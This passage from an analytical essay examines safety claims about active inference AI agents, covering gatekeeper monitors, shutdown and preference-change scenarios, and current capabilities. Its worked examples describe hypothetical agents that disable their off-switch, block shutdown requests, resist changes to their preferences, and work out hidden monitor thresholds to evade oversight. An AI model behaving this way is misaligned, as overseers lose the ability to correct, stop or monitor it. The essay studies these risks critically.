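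Checking works best when the checkers make different mistakes. If three agents each catch 90 per cent of harmful plans and their errors are independent, only one harmful plan in a thousand gets past all of them. If they run on the same language model and miss the same plans, as many as one in ten could get through. Friston and colleagues want a network of agents with diverse experience, which might reduce this overlap in what the agents miss, but they also favour shared models, which could increase it.

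Part of Wen's design also works against the inheritance of preferences. When an agent's prediction errors stop improving, a higher-level agent can create new agents with different preferences and initial beliefs. Wen includes this to help the system escape bad solutions, and he wants some safety constraints to be unchangeable. But this requires a mechanism that keeps those constraints fixed while the system changes other preferences, and he doesn't describe one in detail.

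Modules can limit how far one agent's actions spread, but they don't remove the motive to gain power. If the top agent has that motive, the agents below inherit preferences that help it gain power.

### Gatekeepers for vehicle fleets

The main simulation evidence for a safety mechanism based on free energy concerns monitoring an agent from outside. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied *gatekeepers*, programs that predict where an agent's behaviour will lead and override the agent when the risk is too high. Their affiliations include Gaia Lab and the company Primordia Co.

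A gatekeeper scores the agent's plans against the preferences of the people affected and keeps those preferences hidden from the agent. Walters and colleagues hope that hiding them will make it harder for the agent to exploit flaws in how they are written. Their general risk score can reward information gain, as G does, or penalize it. They recommend penalizing it where safety is critical and unexpected behaviour would be dangerous.

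Twenty-four cars shared a simulated highway. Twelve were background traffic, and the other twelve were study cars that could have gatekeepers. The study cars began in an aggressive "Hotshot" style, following other cars closely and forcing their way into gaps. A gatekeeper could switch its car to a "Defensive" style and back. Walters and colleagues put gatekeepers on four or all twelve study cars and ran each setting 1,200 times, with up to 80 steps per run. They compared the results with those of fleets that always drove in one style.

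Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long. It added up the expected losses from collisions, driving too close to other cars and missing the target speed, then averaged its result with those of nearby gatekeepers. The car switched to defensive driving when this average rose above 2.2 and returned to the Hotshot style when it fell below 1.8. The gap between the thresholds kept cars from switching back and forth too often.

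With gatekeepers on all twelve cars, the fleet drove almost as fast as the Hotshot fleet and nearly as defensively as the Defensive fleet during the first half of the run. Around step 25, its average loss was well below that of either fleet. Its crash record matched the Defensive fleet's for the first half, then diverged. With only four gatekeepers, crashes were slightly but measurably less common than in the Hotshot fleet. For most of the run, 10 to 40 per cent of the study cars were driving defensively.

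These results support monitoring that looks ahead, but they provide little evidence about active inference. The cars followed fixed driving rules and didn't minimize G. The gatekeepers could see everything that mattered, so Walters and colleagues dropped the entropy terms from the risk score. They point out that the remaining score was ordinary expected utility, with later losses counting for less. The same gatekeepers could therefore monitor any kind of agent.

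The study also leaves out what makes power-seeking hard to control. The cars had nothing to gain by evading their gatekeepers, and each gatekeeper had a safe driving style to fall back on. An agent that could predict an override would treat it as an obstacle whenever the override led to outcomes with low probability under C. Hiding the gatekeeper's preferences would make evasion harder, but a curious agent would have a reason to work them out. If it thought two override thresholds equally likely, finding out which one applied would have an epistemic value of 0.69 nats.

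A gatekeeper's loss also has to cover the harm people want to prevent. With the loss in this study, a fleet that drove carefully could take over every charging point in a city without raising an alarm.

### Preferences that an agent can satisfy

One argument for safety is that an agent's preferences can limit its motive to gain power. Friston and colleagues say that an intelligent agent should satisfy many constraints, as organisms do, rather than maximize a single reward. As the fuel example showed, an agent with moderate preferences can reach a point where more of a resource makes its G slightly worse.

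Having several preferences can restrain an agent more than this saturation does. Suppose a robot delivers its parcel 90% of the time and could raise this to 99% by taking a neighbour's charger. C gives "delivered" a probability of 0.99 and, independently, gives "neighbours undisturbed" 0.99. Leaving the charger alone has a total risk of 0.15 nats and taking it has a risk of 4.61, so the robot leaves it alone. If C covered only the parcel, taking the charger would reduce the risk from 0.14 to 0, and the robot would take it.

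This protection covers only the harms that a designer thinks to include, and active inference doesn't require including any. Friston and colleagues count Bayesian reinforcement learning, whose only preference is a very precise one for reward, as a special case of active inference.

Biological preferences are also an awkward model for a machine that people need to be able to switch off. Friston and colleagues say that an intelligent system should seek observations consistent with its continued existence, and give not being eaten as an example of a precise preference. An engineer who copied that part of the theory would give the machine a strong reason to resist shutdown.

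### Whether the agent accepts shutdown

Suppose someone is about to switch off a robot, and the robot can either accept this or disable the switch. Disabling the switch always leads to a finished job, and accepting always leads to "off". The robot would learn nothing from either plan, so both plans have zero epistemic value and each plan's G is −ln C of its outcome. The robot's precision is very high, so it always takes the plan with the lower G. Any remaining probability in C belongs to outcomes that neither plan produces.

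| C(off) | C(job finished) | G of accepting | G of disabling the switch | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 6.91 | 0.69 | Disables the switch |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.69 | Disables the switch |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Is indifferent |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.92 | Seeks shutdown |

Raising C(off) from 0.001 to 0.2 removes most of the penalty for being switched off but doesn't change what the robot does. When C(off) is above 0.5, the robot prefers to be off and will press the switch itself, even if people need it to keep working. No value of C(off) makes the robot keep working until someone wants it to stop, and then stop.

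Lower precision would make the robot accept more often, but only by chance. With C(off) = 0.2 and a precision of γ = 1, it accepts 29 per cent of the time.

The robot is more willing to leave the switch alone if it doesn't know whether anyone will press it. Suppose C(off) is 0.2 and the robot expects a press with probability 0.1. Leaving the switch alone then has a lower G (0.46) than disabling it (0.69), so the robot leaves it alone. It would do so for any probability of a press up to about 0.68, because a mixture of outcomes matches C better than a single guaranteed outcome does. A reward maximizer with ln C as its reward would disable the switch if there was any chance of a press.

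This is a real difference between the two kinds of agent, but it doesn't mean the robot accepts correction. The robot would equally tolerate a faulty switch that went off at random. It also stops tolerating the switch when it sees someone walking over to press it, which is when people most need that tolerance. With C(off) = 0.001, the robot disables the switch once it puts the probability of a press above about 0.5 per cent.

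A designer can do better by defining C over combinations of what people ask and what the robot does. Suppose C gives 0.5 to "nobody asked, still working", 0.4 to "asked, off", and 0.05 to each of the other two combinations. When someone asks the robot to stop, stopping has a G of 0.92 and carrying on has a G of 3.00, so it stops. But if the robot knows that a request is coming and can prevent it by unplugging the phone, it will, because working without being asked to stop has a G of only 0.69. Giving both of the preferred combinations 0.45 would remove that motive, as long as the robot is certain of each plan's outcome.

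The designer of a reward function can use the same approach. In both cases, the agent accepts correction only because someone wrote suitable preferences, which the form of the objective doesn't supply. Wen's claim that minimizing surprise promotes responsiveness to correction has the same problem. If C assigns a low probability to being off, shutdown is surprising and the agent will act to avoid it.

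### Governing agents through their preferences

Wilson and colleagues propose governing agents according to how much empowerment they have. An agent with no empowerment responds only to physical constraints. An agent with an intermediate amount also responds to preference shaping. An agent with a high amount, they argue, needs governance that works through its own model, such as social norms or changes to its preferences.

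They are right that C has more influence on an agent with more options. If every action has the same result, changing the agent's preferences won't change what happens. But their evidence doesn't show that external limits stop working as empowerment rises. Bolting both arms of the T-maze shut after the agent has seen the cue would reduce its empowerment from 1.585 bits to 0, whatever it preferred. Physical limits work by removing options, and an agent can have many options and still be unable to open a locked door.

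Empowerment is also a poor basis for deciding which controls an agent needs. In the T-maze, the agent gained empowerment and then lost all of it in two moves, though its preferences and ability to plan did not change. A regulator who followed the proposal literally would have to change methods at every step.

Governing an agent through its preferences also requires the agent to allow them to be changed. Suppose an agent's C gives a red lamp a probability of 0.8 and a green one 0.2, and engineers want to swap the numbers. The agent predicts that after the swap it will turn the lamp green. Under its present preferences, allowing the swap has a G of 1.61, while preventing it and keeping the lamp red has a G of 0.22, so the agent favors preventing it. The designer of a small simulation can avoid this problem by leaving out any action that affects C. But an agent that understood where its preferences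 were stored and could protect them would have the same reason to resist this correction as the robot had to disable its switch.

### Whether a belief could override preferences

A different worry in some writing on AI alignment is that an advanced agent might believe it is a free-energy minimizer and rank this belief above the preferences its designers installed to keep it safe. The agent might acquire this belief by reading about active inference, even if nobody gave it the belief.

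The best available reply is that the belief alone can't change which plan the agent chooses. If the agent minimizes free energy whatever it does, then "I am a free-energy minimizer" is equally true under every plan. Adding it to C would change every plan's G by the same amount and leave the plans' ranking unchanged. Learning a fact about itself also needn't change the agent's preferences. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, interviewed by Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, explains that the theory represents basic preferences as *fixed priors*, which don't update when observations contradict them. For example, an animal that gets cold acts to warm up instead of coming to expect a lower body temperature.

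Kulveit was describing the theory in general, not answering this worry, and another part of his account partly supports the worry. He says an agent can learn beliefs about its own behaviour that come to work as goals. For example, someone who learns to expect to wear a sweater in cold weather will pick one up before going out. If an agent came to expect to keep minimizing free energy tomorrow, and this expectation worked as a goal, shutdown would frustrate that goal.

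How far this could go depends on the design. If C is a separate table that learning can't alter, the agent can read about active inference without its preferences changing. If its preferences are learned expectations, its designers need some way to keep new ones from outweighing the old. Even then, the danger would come from an expectation of survival or success, which only some plans fulfil, rather than from merely believing that it minimizes free energy.

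### How capable the systems are now

Friston and colleagues set out a timetable for developing active inference that allowed one year for "sophisticated" intelligence, which they equate with what is popularly called artificial general intelligence, and eight years for networks of shared intelligence at roughly the level of superintelligence. In March 2026, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* still treated it as an open question how engineers should build the individual agents for such a network.

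The systems with published results perform much smaller tasks. VERSES reports that AXIOM, its active inference system, learned ten simple arcade-style games with at most 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM had a normalized score of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system from Google DeepMind. In an outside evaluation hosted by VERSES, with ten runs of each game on a single A100 graphics processor, AXIOM scored higher than DreamerV3 in most games.

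In August 2025, VERSES published results for a simulated household robot that tidied a room, prepared groceries and set a table. It reported that the robot succeeded in 67 per cent of attempts, compared with 55 per cent for the best earlier system. The company has an obvious interest in these comparisons, though the outside evaluation gives the game results some support.

The results suggest that active inference agents can learn some tasks efficiently. They are weak evidence about safety, because a program that plays an arcade game can't buy equipment, copy itself to another computer or persuade its operators to leave it running. The agents in the studies of empowerment and survival can do even less, since they live in worlds of 25 or 36 cells and have a handful of actions. If such agents have never tried to take control from people, that may be because they had no way to do it.
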